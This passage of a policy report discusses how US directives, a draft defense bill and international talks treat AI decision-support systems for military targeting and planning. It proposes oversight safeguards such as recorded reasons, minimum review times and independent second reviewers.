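Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the directive leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They say policymakers have paid these systems little attention because a person still makes the final decision. In their view, the software has already narrowed the person's options by then. Supporters of the directive's current scope could reply that a recommendation harms nobody until someone acts on it, and that the law of war already binds whoever does.

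Congress has considered closing the gap. A draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would extend the policy to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the extension would cover operational planning and target development.

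Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that this would be a "big change". In conventional planning, he said, many people with different expertise check one another's work, but it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its answer. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, also supported oversight but worried that officials would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the technology improved.

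National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, directs agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some Biden-era restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, while the House draft would allow a year after the bill becomes law. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it or whether an update would cover decision support. Basumallik and colleagues describe the Senate's version of the bill as much more detailed and caution that the final text could differ from both.

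### International commitments in late 2026

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support as well as weapons. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its abilities and limits, judge when to use it and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and leaves the kind of training to each state. The Berlin experiment suggests that a course of warnings alone would do little.

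Since 2021, the Red Cross has called for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and restrict all others. Its approach to decision-support systems is less specific. In a 2024 article on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, which Dorsey cites, Wen Zhou and Anna Greipl accept that these systems can provide valuable information but say the systems should never replace human judgment in decisions that the law requires people to make.

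Governments discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. But the convention works by consensus, so opposition from countries including the United States and Russia prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". A group of experts will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether it is binding.

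Even a strong treaty from this process might not apply to AI recommendations, because the talks are about autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways to handle decision support: add it to those talks, start a separate process or give it no special treatment. Adding it to the existing talks would use years of work on human control but also subject it to the same deadlock.

A separate UN discussion covers military AI more broadly. States and other groups met in Geneva in June 2026 for informal exchanges under a General Assembly resolution. Human Rights Watch asked them for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards are in place.

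### A right to refuse, but not to propose

None of the main texts requires a system to let users enter a plan of their own.

| Text | Does it cover decision support? | What it provides for refusing or stopping | Must users be able to enter their own plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Yes, when it contributes to an attack | People must cancel or suspend an attack if the target proves not to be military | No |
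| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No, according to its critics | Human judgment over the use of force | No |
| Political Declaration | Yes | Safeguards such as being able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly | No |
| House draft for 2027 | Yes | Requirements for operators to intervene and override | No |
| UN mandate for 2027–28 | No, autonomous weapons only | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted |

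For target nominations, a right to refuse secures most of what these texts are meant to protect, because refusing a wrong target spares the people there. It helps a planning staff much less. In the bridge problem, the operations officer could reject the south bridge under any of these rules but still have no way to enter the mill crossing into the system.

A procurement rule could fill this gap by requiring planning software to accept a user's course of action and test it as it tests its own. The officer could then compare travel times and losses for the mill and the south bridge on one screen. The software would also need to let users add facts, such as the shallow water at the mill, or it would reject the plan for the same reason it failed to suggest it.

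### Three practical safeguards

If officers must explain in writing only when they depart from a recommendation, following it is quicker and leaves less for an investigator to criticise. Asking for a reason in both cases would remove that difference. A useful entry might read "followed: two recent images show the launcher" or "departed: the plan ignores cloud over the target". Officers should write it before they know the outcome, since hindsight makes almost any decision easier to explain. The records would also show how often officers depart from right and wrong recommendations, at least where later evidence reveals which were right.

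Reviewers can manage to write a reason for every decision when there are few recommendations. At 1,000 recommendations a day, spending one minute on each reason would take 42 percent of the five reviewers' time, and they would probably start pasting in stock phrases. The software could instead ask for a reason in one in 20 cases, chosen at random, whether the reviewer follows the recommendation or departs from it. That would take about 50 minutes a day in total.

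**Minimum review times.** A ten-minute minimum would stop a team from approving a target in 20 seconds, but the five reviewers could then handle only 240 recommendations a day. Reviewing 1,000 a day would take 21 people. The minimum would therefore be most useful as a limit on volume, because commanders would have to add reviewers or accept fewer targets. The rule would need an exception for urgent threats, and commanders could be tempted to overuse that exception.

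Giving people more time doesn't guarantee that they will think more carefully. An officer can wait for a timer to run out without thinking further, and some of the Berlin students looked at all the evidence they needed and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Greipl thinks time restrictions and other rules meant to make people engage with the output may reduce the risks but are unlikely to be enough.

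One check is a second reviewer who reaches a separate conclusion from the evidence without having seen the recommendation. The simulation by Berger and colleagues supports this approach. Skitka and Mosier's research on two-person crews suggests that a colleague who only countersigns is a weaker check.

Giving the second reviewer a veto stops more wrong target nominations but also more right ones. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and that each reviewer independently catches half of the wrong ones but also rejects a tenth of the right ones. One reviewer would stop 15 wrong nominations and 97 right ones. If either of two reviewers could reject a target, they would stop about 22 wrong nominations and 184 right ones. The second veto would therefore block roughly 12 more right nominations for each extra error caught.

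The loss may be acceptable when an error could kill a family and the force can return to a rejected target later. For courses of action, it would make more sense to treat a disagreement as a reason to look again, because a staff that discards a good plan has to find another. The second reviewer also needs separate information, because two people who consult the same outdated database can both conclude that a school is a military building.
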